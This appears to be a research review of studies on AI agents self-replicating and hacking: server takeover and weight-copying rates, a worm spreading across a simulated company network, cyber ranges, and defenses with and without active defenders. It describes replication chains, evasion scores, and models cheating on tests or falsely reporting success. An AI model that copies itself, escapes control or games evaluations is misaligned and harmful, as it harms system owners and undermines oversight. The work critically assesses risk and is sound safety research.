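The main result was the improvement from one generation of models to the next. "What is genuinely new is the trajectory," said Casanova-Mazet, an expert quoted in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*, pointing to the rise from 6% to 81% for Anthropic's models and from 0% to 33% for OpenAI's. The counts for Anthropic's models, excluding refusals, are below.

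| Milestone | Opus 4 | Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs | 36 | 37 | 36 |
| Full control of the server | 36 | 37 | 35 |
| Weights copied to the server | 8 | 32 | 35 |
| Model software started | 4 | 26 | 34 |
| Copy answered requests | 2 | 6 | 29 |

Opus 4 and Opus 4.5 took over the server every time, and Opus 4.6 failed only once. The models improved only in the later steps, moving the very large weights file and getting complicated software to run. Opus 4 mostly failed to move the weights. Opus 4.5 usually moved them, but only 6 of the 26 copies it started gave an answer. RepliBench had found the same weakness in models from early 2025, which makes it more likely that the improvement is real and not an artifact of Palisade's server.

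The experiment also cannot show whether these models became better at breaking in, because the oldest model already succeeded in all 36 of its attempts. The table would look the same whether Opus 4.6 is much better than Opus 4 at attacking well-kept machines or no better at all.

The smaller open models did find the break-in difficult. Qwen3.6-27B obtained the server's login details in just over half of its runs, and Qwen3.5-35B-A3B in only 10 of 25, so for them the server tested both the break-in and the copying that followed. Air and colleagues conclude that Qwen3.6-27B already matches the larger GPT-5.4 because both scored 33%, but the samples are consistent with a wide range of success rates, roughly 22% to 47% for Qwen3.6-27B and 20% to 50% for GPT-5.4. The two models also had different tasks. Qwen3.6-27B had to copy its own, smaller set of weights and handed that step to a second agent,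 whereas GPT-5.4 did everything in one session and had to move the 119 gigabytes of Qwen3.5-122B-A10B.

Counting refusals as failures, Opus 4.6 succeeded in 29 of 40 runs (72%) and Qwen3.6-27B in 16 of 59 (27%). Qwen3.5-122B-A10B's success rate fell from 19% to 7% when refusals were counted this way. Refusals varied widely by model and stage of the experiment, and the wording of the prompt also affected them.

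A worm's copies must also be able to replicate. Air and colleagues tested this by saving the state of a server after a successful run and using it as the starting machine for the next attack. Qwen3.5-122B-A10B succeeded in 9 of 47 runs at the first hop (19%), 10 of 114 at the second (9%) and 6 of 94 at the third (6%). Chance could account for part of the fall, especially between the second and third hops.

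In most of these runs, the researchers' own software started the new copy and gave it its instructions, so the agent did not have to complete the step that would let replication continue by itself. Air and colleagues also tried a stricter version in which the agent had to start the new copy itself. Qwen3.5-122B-A10B produced a working copy in 2 of 32 such runs and Qwen3.6-35B-A3B in 1 of 16. Both rates are 6%, lower than the 19% and 13% in the standard version, but there were too few runs to say by how much.

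The four-machine chain that Qwen3.6-27B completed from a single prompt is the best evidence that an agent can keep replicating without this help. If the 33% rate from the single-server test had applied to each of the chain's three hops, only one chain in 27 would have finished. One chain is not enough to tell whether the rented machines suited the agent better than the containers did or the researchers were lucky. The researchers stopped the chain after the third copy, when the last machine could still attack another.

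Jamieson O'Reilly, a security specialist quoted in Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply*, compared the kind of environment Palisade used to "soft jelly". Air and colleagues had already acknowledged much of this weakness in their paper. Their targets had no web-application firewall, no limit on repeated requests, no intrusion detection and no security software installed. They say their main contribution concerns what happens after a break-in succeeds, while other researchers are measuring how well models exploit flaws.

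That answer works for the comparison between generations, because the improvement was in the copying. It works less well for the 81%, because the targets were as poorly defended against copying as they were against the break-in. The same security software that might block an attack might also catch the copying, and a careful administrator might have barred the server from downloading software.

How visible the copying would be depends on the victim. Air and colleagues point out that organisations that develop AI move large models around and start model servers all the time. A replicating agent's traffic could look like ordinary work on such a network, while it would be very unusual on a shop's web server. But the shop's server probably has no GPU. The machines most able to run a copy may therefore also be the ones where a copy is hardest to notice. This supports the researchers' concern,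 but a test with no monitoring cannot examine it.

### Spreading through a simulated company

In the largest experiment so far, Guan and colleagues, at the University of Toronto and other institutions, built an imitation company network of 33 virtual machines, including Linux servers, Windows systems and household-type devices. In each of 15 runs, they released a worm from one machine and let it run for seven days. The worm used an open model from 2025 that fits on a single GPU, with no extra training. The worm had no information about the network's layout or the machines' flaws, so it had to explore the network, choose targets and work out an attack for each.

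The researchers planted at least one flaw in every machine. Some were catalogued software flaws, drawn partly from lists of flaws known to have been exploited, and others were common mistakes such as default passwords. The worm could rewrite its own code, and sometimes did, so the researchers did not trust its logs. A separate system checked each machine directly for signs of a takeover, which makes the counts more reliable than an agent's own report of success.

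On average the worm correctly identified 31.3 flaws per run, gained administrator-level control of 23.1 machines and started a copy of itself on 20.4. It therefore gained control of 70% of the 33 machines. Guan and colleagues say that it exploited 73.8% of the network, but that percentage is 23.1 divided by the 31.3 flaws identified. Their figure for copies, 61.8%, is a share of all 33 machines.

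The choice of denominator matters more for single attempts, of which there were 954 across the 15 runs.

| Stage | Attempts that got this far | Share of the previous stage | Share of all attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack attempted | 954 | | 100% |
| Flaw correctly identified | 785 | 82% | 82% |
| Administrator-level control | 346 | 44% | 36% |
| Copy started | 306 | 88% | 32% |

Exploitation succeeded in 36% of all attempts, and 32% ended in a copy. The paper gives the exploitation rate over all attempts as 44%, but that is the rate among attempts that had already found the right flaw. Most failures after the model identified the right flaw came from mistakes in its attack code, and in about a quarter of these failures it could not find the flaw's exact location.

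The worm took about three attempts to make each copy but still reached most of the network, because when one copy failed against a machine, another would later try a different approach. Guan and colleagues present this persistence as a strength of the design, which it is on a network where nothing responds to attacks. But each run included about 43 attempts that produced no copy, and any of those could have raised an alarm if monitoring had been switched on. Security staff responding to one alarm might have closed off several machines at once. The worm's success rate per attempt may therefore be a better guide to how it would perform on a monitored network than the number of machines it reached.

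In the main runs, a "copy" was also less than a full replica, because the worm installed only its harness on each new machine. The harness then sent its queries to a shared pool of GPUs outside the simulated machines. This pool ran inference for every worm, because the researchers had 30 GPUs and wanted to run several simulated companies at once. Only 5 of the 33 machines were designated as having GPUs, so even with real GPUs attached, at most five machines per run could have held both the harness and a model.

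This was partly deliberate. Guan and colleagues imagine a worm in which machines without GPUs extend its reach and rely on machines with GPUs for reasoning. They also assume that the worm has already hijacked some GPUs earlier in its spread. To test whether it could set up a model for itself, they ran a separate trial with GPUs attached, and it succeeded in 22 of 32 attempts (68.8%). They argue that the shared pool did not inflate the number of machines reached, because a worm that failed to set up a new model would fall back on an existing one. They accept that the pool may have made the spread look faster, since a real worm starting from one GPU might have had to wait its turn.

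The 88% success rate for starting a copy on a captured machine is also partly due to tools the researchers built. The model kept making errors when it tried to prepare unfamiliar machines by itself, so they gave it purpose-built tools for the job and left it to deal with whatever went wrong. Air and colleagues, by contrast, used general-purpose harnesses. Both choices are reasonable, since a criminal group could build such tools too, whereas a model acting on its own initiative would have to start with whatever harness it had. According to *U of T researchers demonstrate AI worm could target any online device*, from U of T Engineering News, building a worm like this one still takes technical expertise.

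The design deals well with the common objection that a model may have read about planted flaws in training. Three machines had flaws disclosed in April and May 2026, after the model's training ended. The worm could look up public information about these flaws while it ran, and it gained full control in 41 of 67 attempts (61%), evidently without depending on memorised attacks. However, the researchers had placed the relevant documents within its reach and made sure that no machine with these flaws had been patched. The experiment therefore could not measure how many machines in the real world stay unpatched in the weeks after a disclosure.

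Guan and colleagues' biggest simplification, which they acknowledge, was that every machine on their network had a way in and there were no active defences. A production network would mix vulnerable machines with hardened ones and carry ordinary traffic. The researchers describe the experiment as a test of reasoning about individual flaws, and say it did not test whether the worm could find scarce targets.

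The worm made about 64 attempts per run. If the researchers had added 297 machines with no flaw, so that only one machine in ten was vulnerable, and the worm could not tell them apart, roughly six of those attempts would have fallen on vulnerable machines. At the same 32% success rate, it would have made about two copies in a week instead of 20. The true number might be lower, since fewer copies would have made fewer attempts. It might also be higher, because a good agent would learn to give up quickly on a hardened machine. The experiment gives some reason to doubt that it would, however, because when the worm misidentified a flaw, it had often hallucinated one or focused on a harmless service, and it could make both mistakes many more times in a network full of sound machines.

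Other choices limited the worm's capabilities. The researchers deliberately left out features that would help it hide or resist removal, and they did not use the strongest models available. They attribute the prototype's limits to its particular model and design, and maintain that these limits do not undermine the basic finding that an agent can reason about its targets, copy itself and use stolen computing power in one continuous process. The experiment supports this as a claim about what is possible, although the main runs and the GPU trial each tested only part of the process.

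Coverage of the study often went further. The headline of the university's own article describes the worm as able to target "any online device", and Nicolas Papernot, one of the researchers, expects the cost of attacks to drop to nearly zero after launch. An expert quoted in Scientific American's *Scientists just built a powerful AI computer worm that learns* took the work as a reason to develop countermeasures soon. The expert's conclusion requires the least evidence, because defenders can reasonably prepare for a worm that works on badly kept networks without knowing how common those networks are. The claim about any online device depends on the share of networks that are that badly kept, which the experiment set at 100%.

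### What the researchers supplied

The designs partly complement each other. Palisade's agents moved full sets of weights but did not have to search for a target. The Toronto worm searched for targets, but in its main runs it did not take the model with it. Anthropic's experiments used the cheapest and most varied hardware but involved no break-in. Combining the best result from each into one imaginary agent would be a mistake, because no agent has faced all of these difficulties together, and the Palisade counts show how much can go wrong between stages.

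The table shows what each experiment provided. The limits in the last column come from the researchers who ran each experiment, except the limit for Pan and colleagues, which Air and colleagues identified.

| Experiment | Target | Way in | Hardware | Defences | Main stated limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR, 2023 | Separate tasks | Separate tasks | Separate tasks | Not part of the score | Cannot rule out replication by the next generation of models |
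| AI Security Institute, RepliBench | Separate tasks | Mostly simulated services | Supplied for each task | Simple security in some tasks | Passing every part does not guarantee replication from end to end |
| Pan and colleagues, 2025 | Supplied | Direct access | Supplied | No break-in to defend against | Leaves out breaking in |
| Zhou and Freeman, eight-machine trials | Found on a small network | Open port with no login | Emulated devices, with the directing model on a separate server | Nothing guarding the port | Upper bound on success in the world |
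| Air and colleagues | Named in the prompt | One easy planted flaw | GPUs and disk space supplied | None | Did not test finding vulnerable machines, probably the main bottleneck |
| Guan and colleagues | Found on a network of 33 machines | At least one planted flaw in every machine | Shared GPU pool in the main runs | Logging, but no active defence | Did not test finding scarce targets or evading monitoring |

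## Hacking contests, cyber ranges and the effect of added realism

The replication experiments differ in so many ways that comparing them cannot show how much any single simplification matters. Tests of hacking ability are more useful for this because researchers have run many more of them, on targets ranging from one puzzle to a simulated company, and a few studies gave the same model similar tasks with and without a realistic complication. But these tests cover only the part of replication that involves getting into machines and moving between them.

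### What a capture-the-flag challenge supplies

In a CTF, the organisers name the target that holds the hidden flag and guarantee that it has a flaw, and nobody defends it. *PACEbench* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) calls this guarantee a "presumption of guilt". It helps contestants a good deal, because they know a way in exists and can keep looking for it, whereas an attacker on an ordinary network has to decide when to give up on one machine and try another.

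Cybench, for some time the best-known benchmark of this kind for AI models, has 40 tasks. Its designers measured each task's difficulty by how long the first human team took to solve it, and He and colleagues report that the hardest took 747 times as long as the easiest. The benchmark no longer distinguishes between leading models. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues, 2026) cites Anthropic's score of 93% for Claude Opus 4.6 with one attempt per task, and Anthropic has since released several stronger models. The paper also cites a rise in scores from 6% to over 75% in twenty months on benchmarks in this format.

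The AI Security Institute (AISI) has seen the same thing with its own puzzles. No model could complete its expert-level tasks before April 2025. A year later, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported that Anthropic's Mythos Preview succeeded on them 73% of the time. Soon afterwards, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview solved all six of the longest tasks in one suite on every attempt, and that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved five of them on every attempt. Both models were limited to 2.5 million tokens per task. AISI keeps this cap because without it the models succeed too often for the suite to measure how long a task they can handle.

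A test on which most models score near the maximum can hide large differences between them. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compares GPT-6 Astra with OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol on short, separate tasks. GPT-6 Astra averaged 100% both on simulated network attacks and on finding and exploiting flaws, while GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 94% and 85%. Yet GPT-6 Astra succeeded in every run it completed on AISI's hardest range, and GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in none.

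Failures compound over a chain of steps, as in the earlier example of a five-step replication. If an attack needs 32 steps in a row, a model that succeeds at each step 94% of the time will complete 14% of its attacks, and one that succeeds 99% of the time will complete 72%. Retries would narrow the gap, but a small difference in success rates on single puzzles can still become a large one over a long attack.

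Published solutions cause a different problem, because players often write up the puzzles they have solved and a model may know an answer from training or look it up. CTFusion, a benchmark that takes its puzzles from live contests, detected 71 cases of memorised answers, and He and colleagues report that success fell by 29% once its designers removed them. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues had to discard their best run on a commercial practice network because Opus 4.6 had found solutions online. It had apparently captured 19 of 27 flags, of which the researchers accepted 14. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that all five models in an AISI study tried shortcuts or prohibited actions.

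The age of the flaws matters too. According to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, the model scored 100% on the ExploitBench benchmark but 39.0% on a version rebuilt with flaws from the previous three months. Familiarity probably explains some of the difference, since models can train on public analyses of older flaws, but the recent flaws may also be harder. An agent loose on the internet would not need recent flaws if enough machines still had the older ones.

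Despite these weaknesses, evaluators have good reasons to keep using CTFs. Flags show whether an attempt succeeded, which matters because models sometimes report success after doing nothing. Liu and colleagues kept flags in their more realistic tests partly for this reason. CTFs are also quick to run. In the talk *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, the speaker says AISI committed early to automated tests partly because it often has only a short time with a model before release.

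Larger environments take longer to build, and they can fail during testing. AISI spent five months on its hardest range. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues lost eight of their ten runs with Opus 4.5 on the practice network to dropped connections and tools that hung. They also mention a commercial attack-and-defence service that the provider has since closed, so nobody can repeat the experiments that depended on it. Tasks that are quick to build also allow larger samples. AISI estimates the rate of progress from its puzzles rather than its ranges because it had only two ranges in May.

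### Complications added one at a time

The smallest step away from invented puzzles is to use flaws found in real software. According to He and colleagues, CVE-Bench contains 40 real CVEs in web applications and gives partial credit for reaching milestones. Using real CVEs makes the flaws more realistic but not the situation, because the agent still attacks an application that the researchers know is vulnerable.

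Liu and colleagues built PACEbench to vary the agent's situation as well. It starts with 17 single machines, each with one real CVE. The share of human practitioners who had exploited each CVE ranged from 30% to 86%. The benchmark then places similar flaws in networks of several machines, without telling the agent how many are vulnerable. Some of these networks include fully patched copies of ordinary applications as distractions. In a third group of tasks, the agent has to break into one machine to reach the next. In the last group, the vulnerable machine is behind a web application firewall, which blocks suspicious requests. The researchers gave each model five attempts at every challenge and counted the challenge as solved if any attempt succeeded.

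| Model | Single machine | Several machines | Chain of machines | Behind a firewall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 41% | 26% | 27% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 29% | 21% | 0% | 0% |
| o4-mini | 29% | 16% | 7% | 0% |
| Qwen3-32B | 12% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The researchers tested seven models, and all of them scored zero against the firewalls. (The table omits two DeepSeek models that solved almost nothing, and GPT-5-mini, whose published score on chains is inconsistent with its overall score.)

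A more complicated network cut Claude 3.7 Sonnet's success by about a third, and a firewall cut it to zero. The firewall result comes from only three challenges. Liu and colleagues also used the latest versions of three well-known firewalls, none with a publicly known weakness, so an agent had to find its own way past them. An out-of-date or badly configured firewall might have reduced success much less.

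The first result changes with the harness. Liu and colleagues also ran Claude 3.7 Sonnet in a second harness, CAI, where its scores were lower by 0.18 on single machines, 0.05 on several machines and 0.20 on chains. Subtracting those differences gives roughly 23%, 21% and 7%. Compared with single machines, extra machines hardly lowered the score in CAI, while chains lowered it by more than two-thirds. The two harnesses therefore give quite different estimates of how much network complexity reduces success on PACEbench.

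Some of the failures also had little to do with hacking. The open models often ran out of room for the long record of commands and results that a larger network produces, and models released since then can usually handle more text. Choosing a target may be a more lasting difficulty. Several models could exploit one particular flaw on a single machine, but none could when the same flaw was in a larger network. Liu and colleagues attribute this to the harmless machines around it, but by their own definition networks of that type contain none, so perhaps other vulnerable machines distracted the models. Similar evidence comes from PentestEval, a benchmark that scores the stages of an attack separately. He and colleagues report that models did worst at the decision-making stage.

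Harness designers have responded to this. In Incalmo, as He and colleagues describe it, a language model makes the plan and specialised agents carry it out. This design could reduce how much complexity lowers performance without changing the underlying model, which is another reason not to treat a drop measured in one harness as a fixed property of real networks.

These models are all from 2025, so their scores are out of date. The comparison between conditions is still useful because the same researchers ran the same models under the same rules, except that the harder tasks allowed more steps.

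### The AI Security Institute's ranges

AISI's cyber ranges combine the stages of an attack. AISI describes them as networks built by experts, with a chain of flaws that starts after the attacker has gained some access. The early ranges had no active defenders, hardly any defensive software, and no penalty for setting off alerts.

The Last Ones, the best known of them, simulates a 32-step attack on a company network, from reconnaissance to taking over the whole network. AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to complete it. In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to finish it, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts with a limit of 100 million tokens per attempt. It completed 22 steps on average, while the next best model, Opus 4.6, completed 16. Mythos Preview's performance was still improving as it approached the token limit, so these completion rates depend on that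 limit as well as on the network.

A second range, Cooling Tower, includes industrial control equipment. The first version of Mythos Preview failed to complete it, but AISI warned that this did not show the model was bad at attacking industrial systems, because it had got stuck in the ordinary office part of the network. The newer version finished Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts.

The designers of both ranges left a route for the agent to find, but they left none in Zero Energy. This range imitates the network of a company doing sensitive commercial research and follows many standard defensive practices. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that AISI built it with the security firm SpecterOps and that the National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) gives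 the results of tests run with the models' cyber safeguards switched off.

| Range | Planted route | Model | Complete solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Yes | Mythos Preview, first version | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Yes | Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Yes | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Yes | Mythos Preview, newer version | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | No | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
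| Zero Energy | No | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 |
| Zero Energy | No | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

An infrastructure fault cut short a twelfth run by GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. If those runs were independent, its true success rate on this range is at least 78%, at 95% confidence.

The models changed along with the ranges, and AISI cannot say exactly how much harder Zero Energy is than The Last Ones, so the results in the table don't show that realism makes attacks easier. To measure the effect of removing the planted route, AISI would have to run one model on the same network with and without it.

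Both Astra models did, however, find routes that nobody had placed for them. This weakens one possible objection to the replication experiments, which is that agents succeed only when researchers have left an opening on purpose, as they had in each of those experiments. AISI says the models formed hypotheses, tested them and built their own tools, "original and experimental security research" that it had not seen in its ranges before.

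How far this applies depends on what Zero Energy provided. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) lists several limits that AISI disclosed. A configuration mistake gave the models more initial access to internal systems than the designers intended. The models had no passwords, but they started in roughly the position of an attacker who had already broken in. The network was also smaller than most companies', with no cloud systems or real users. This gave the models less to search, but it also removed some routes an attacker might use, such as a careless employee. AISI plans to test break-ins from outside separately from movement within the network.

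A network with no planted route can still contain many accidental ones. Every company network has some, but nobody knows whether Zero Energy has more or fewer than usual. Zero Energy is therefore a better test of whether an agent can find a flaw than of how often the agent would encounter a network with a flaw it could find.

How easily an agent could spread also depends on the time and money it needs for each network. Constantin reports that GPT-6.2 Astra took a median of 15.4 hours and $168 per solution, while GPT-6 Astra took 42.6 hours and $429. The widely quoted time of 5 hours and 18 minutes was the fastest single run. These are low prices for a criminal attacking one valuable company. But an agent that had to attack 100 such networks to find one with suitable hardware would need 64 days and nearly $17,000 at GPT-6.2 Astra's median rate, unless it worked on several at once or learned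 to recognise poor targets early.

Both Astra models are closed, so an agent would have to steal their weights before it could copy itself. The best open-weight models are somewhat weaker. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) compares an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI with one that Anthropic released in June. The two models performed about equally on three new ranges with stronger security, but neither completed the institute's hardest range. Anyone can download Kimi K3.1 Pro and remove its safeguards, so its scores are more relevant than Astra's to the danger of deliberate release.

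Evaluators disagree on what counts as a hard target. A model reaches OpenAI's "Critical" cybersecurity threshold if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened, critical real-world systems without human help, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets given only a general goal. AISI says its results support OpenAI's view that both Astra models have reached this level. Irregular, which also tested GPT-6 Astra, found that it could pose a meaningful risk to real systems but saw no successful attacks on "fully hardened targets". Both findings could be correct if AISI and Irregular define "hardened" differently. A score against a hardened network is therefore hard to interpret without a list of the defences.

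### What an active defender changes

Zero Energy had automated security controls but no team watching for intruders. The best source of evidence about defenders who respond is an experiment by Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, who ran the same attacks with and without such defenders. Opus 4.6 was the attacker, and the defenders were also AI agents. The researchers used two simulated networks and ended each session after an hour.

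| Defence | Flags captured, 6 machines | Flags captured, 30 machines |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6 of 6 | 20 of 30 |
| One defender on a single machine | 4 of 6 | 18 to 21 of 30, depending on where it was |
| A separate defender on every machine | 0 of 6 | 0 of 30 |
| One defender with control of every machine | 0 of 6 | 0 of 30 |

Defending every machine stopped the attacker, but defending only one made little difference on the larger network. The ten web servers there all had the same flaw, so when a defender secured one, the attacker used another. The paper slightly overstates the defenders' success. Its introduction reports that the attacker's success fell from 100% to zero on both networks, but the attacker had captured only two-thirds of the flags on the larger one when nobody defended it. The paper also reports 33% success for a defender in a case where the attacker took 20 flags, the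 same number as with no defence.

The zeros are limited evidence because of how the defenders won. On the larger network, they made every server unreachable by blocking incoming connections. A business could not do this for long, because its customers and staff need the servers, but the experiment's scoring did not include whether legitimate users could still connect.

Timing also mattered. The defenders finished their first round of hardening in 3 to 15 minutes, while an attacker facing no defenders needed at least 22 minutes to capture its first flag, so the defenders mostly closed the openings before the attacker could use them. For the earlier calculation of spread per host, the experiment is therefore better evidence about the chance that a host has a usable flaw than about the chance that somebody notices a successful break-in and stops it. Real security teams both fix flaws and respond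 to break-ins, but they rarely get to repair the whole network just as an attack begins.

Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues repeated the comparison on two professional exercises from CYBER RANGES, a company that trains military and government clients. The defender received administrator passwords, a description of the network and a 30-minute head start. In a military intelligence exercise, the attacker went from taking all 16 machines to taking none. On a simulated company network, it took 45% fewer machines and advanced about a third as fast.

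When a smaller model defended the company network instead, the attacker took 11 of 13 machines, the same number as with no defender. The smaller model spotted the intruder ten times faster than Opus 4.6 did, but it failed to change the passwords and locked itself out. An evaluation that records only whether an alarm went off could therefore overestimate how well a monitored network would resist an attack.

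Most of the researchers work for Alias Robotics, which developed the smaller model, and several work for CYBER RANGES. Both companies would benefit if more evaluators used AI defenders. The contrast between full and partial coverage is still convincing because it appeared on both the 6-machine and 30-machine networks and with either model defending.

Partial defence is less reassuring against replication than against some other attacks. Protecting a database stops a thief who wants only that database, but a replicating agent can use any machine capable of running it. In this experiment, at least 18 of the 30 flags could still be reached when one machine had a defender. But a network may have few suitable machines. If a company has only two servers with powerful GPUs, a defender could prevent replication by protecting those two, even while losing much of the rest of the network.

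### Whether puzzle scores predict range scores

Puzzle scores roughly indicate which models will succeed on a network. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues chose Opus 4.6 as their attacker partly because it led on Cybench, and it was the only one of their three models that could sustain an attack in every environment. The smaller defensive model captured none of the 164 flags on their simulated networks. In PACEbench, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the best score on single machines and led or tied for the lead on networks of several machines, while the open models were at or near the bottom in both.

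Puzzles are much worse at separating models of similar ability. Gemini 2.5 Flash and o4-mini had identical scores on PACEbench's single machines, but Gemini did better on networks of several machines and o4-mini did better on chains. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 both came close to the maximum on AISI's longest puzzles. They solved The Last Ones 6 and 3 times out of 10 respectively, which is too little data to establish a difference between them. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reports the sceptics' point that GPT-5.5 was on par with Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks, and the results on The Last Ones are consistent with that.

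GPT-5.6 Sol's results are a bigger problem for evaluations that rely on puzzles. It was only 6 and 15 percentage points behind GPT-6 Astra on Irregular's short tasks, but never solved Zero Energy. AISI says it might have done so with more time, more tokens or different instructions. Even so, nobody would have predicted from the short-task scores that Sol would score 0% and Astra 100%. A long attack requires persistence and keeping track of earlier discoveries, which short puzzles don't test well. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that AISI increasingly sees attack skills emerging from general improvements in autonomy and programming, which would help explain why scores on separate hacking tasks miss some of the change in attack ability.

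Puzzle scores are an even weaker guide to how often a model will succeed. Opus 4.6 scored 93% on Cybench, captured 52% of the flags on the commercial practice network and 41% on the simulated networks of Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, and completed half the steps of The Last Ones on average. Added realism may not explain all of this decline, because the time limits also differed. The practice network allowed about eight hours and the simulated networks one hour, while AISI set its limit in tokens. With more time, Opus 4.6 might have captured many more flags on the simulated networks. The harnesses differed as well, and an average number of steps measures something different from a share of flags.

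Comparing results can be misleading even within a single organisation, because token budgets differ between tests. AISI allows up to 2.5 million tokens on its easier puzzles, up to 50 million on its harder ones and 100 million on its ranges. A model that solves a range after struggling with puzzles may have benefited from the larger budget, which could hide part of the effect of added realism.

### Newer models and defended networks

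In comparisons within one study, the effect of added realism ranges from almost none to total failure. Adding machines reduced Claude 3.7 Sonnet's successes by about a third in one harness and hardly at all in another. A defender on one machine in 30 had little effect on Opus 4.6, but covering every machine stopped it completely. No single correction factor could therefore convert a laboratory score into a success rate on real networks.

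Whether the discount is shrinking depends on the kind of defence. In 2025, none of the seven models tested in PACEbench got past a firewall. In November 2026, both Astra models broke into a network with automated security controls and no planted route. The tests differ too much to give a rate of improvement, but evaluators can no longer assume that fixed defences that stopped every model tested a year earlier will stop the best ones.

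No comparable result exists for defenders who respond. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues argue that ranges with AI defenders will stay difficult because attackers and defenders both improve as models improve. Their experiment cannot test this because the defended runs used only one attacking model. On the networks of 6 and 30 machines, a model that captured no flags as an attacker defended just as well as Opus 4.6. Defence on those networks must have been much easier than attack, and a stronger attacker might change that.

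Irregular provides the only direct comparison between newer models on this point. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on the company's network attack and exploitation tasks but only 52% on evasion, where GPT-5.6 Sol scored 51%. If those tasks reflect what happens on a monitored network, the model got better at breaking in but not noticeably better at staying hidden, and its scores on undefended targets would exaggerate its progress. AISI's results can't confirm this, because nobody was looking for the intruder in Zero Energy. Kimi K3.1 Pro and Anthropic's Mythos 5 did not complete AISI's hardest range, but Mythos 5 dates from June, so that result does not show how Anthropic's or Google's latest models would do there.

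## Live networks and real incidents

Researchers prepared all the networks described so far, and most of the targets had been deliberately made vulnerable. Agents have also worked on systems that people set up for their own use, with permission in one university trial and without it in several other cases. These cases show whether agents can get into machines as their owners left them. Only the trial has a reasonably complete record of who tried and what they found, so the other cases are better evidence of what is possible than of how often it works.

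### An authorised trial at a university

Companies hire penetration testers to attack their systems and report the weaknesses. *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (Lin, Jones and colleagues, 2025) compared ten of these professionals with several AI agents on the computer science networks of a large university. The networks had about 8,000 hosts, mostly Unix machines, in 12 subnets, seven of them open to the internet. The university scanned for flaws every month and enforced strict patching. Each participant started with a student-level account.

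The researchers' own agent, ARTEMIS, has a supervising model that assigns tasks to other models and a checker that tries to reproduce each finding before submitting it. They ran one version with GPT-5 alone and another with a mixture of models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Each valid finding earned points for technical difficulty and severity.

| Participant | Findings submitted | Valid findings | Score |
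|---|---|---|---|
| Highest-scoring professional | 13 | 13 | 111.4 |
| ARTEMIS, mixed models | 11 | 9 | 95.2 |
| ARTEMIS, GPT-5 | 11 | 6 | 53.2 |
| Codex, GPT-5 | 7 | 4 | 38.6 |
| Lowest-scoring professional | 3 | 3 | 25.4 |
| CyAgent, Claude Sonnet 4 | 7 | 4 | 23.6 |
| CyAgent, GPT-5 | 5 | 4 | 19.4 |

The mixed version of ARTEMIS came second overall and cost $59 an hour. In their abstract, Lin and colleagues mention this ranking alongside a cost of $18 an hour, compared with $60 for a professional, but the $18 version used only GPT-5 and beat five of the ten professionals. Over ten hours, each valid finding cost roughly $30 with the GPT-5 version, $66 with the mixed version and $87 with the average professional. These figures leave out the researcher who watched each agent throughout and the work of sorting true findings from false ones.

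The agents made more false reports than the professionals, eight of whom submitted nothing invalid. In one case ARTEMIS reported that it had logged in with a default password when the server had sent it back to the login page. A penetration testing client can discard such a report, but a replicating agent that made the same mistake might move on from a machine it had not entered, or try to copy itself to one it did not control.

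The trial also allows a direct comparison between puzzle scores and results on a live network, because the researchers ran GPT-5 in the same two harnesses on both. On Cybench, GPT-5 solved 48.6% of the tasks in ARTEMIS and 45.9% in CyAgent, a simpler harness, and Lin and colleagues attributed the difference to chance. On the university network, it scored 53.2 in ARTEMIS and 19.4 in CyAgent. The Cybench results gave no reason to expect this nearly threefold difference, although its size is uncertain because each harness had only one run with GPT-5 on the live network. A plausible reason for the gap is that CyAgent ended its own run in just under two hours, whereas ARTEMIS could summarise its progress, clear its memory and continue for 16 hours.

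Other harnesses did even worse. Incalmo, the harness with a separate planning model, found nothing because its fixed sequence of tasks stalled during early exploration. Two more agents refused the task, although ARTEMIS used the same underlying models and never refused. A model's refusal rate in one harness may therefore be a poor predictor of whether it will refuse in another.

Lin and colleagues then asked why ARTEMIS had missed some flaws that the professionals found. For four of these flaws, they gave the GPT-5 version hints at five levels of detail, with one attempt at each level. It found three of the flaws with the most detailed hints and one when told only which machine to look at. It found every flaw with at least one level of hint, and the researchers conclude that its main difficulty was recognising weaknesses, not exploiting them. Replication tests that name the server give a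 hint that was enough for only one of these four flaws. If the named server also has a single easy flaw, the test removes most of the difficulty that ARTEMIS had on the live network.

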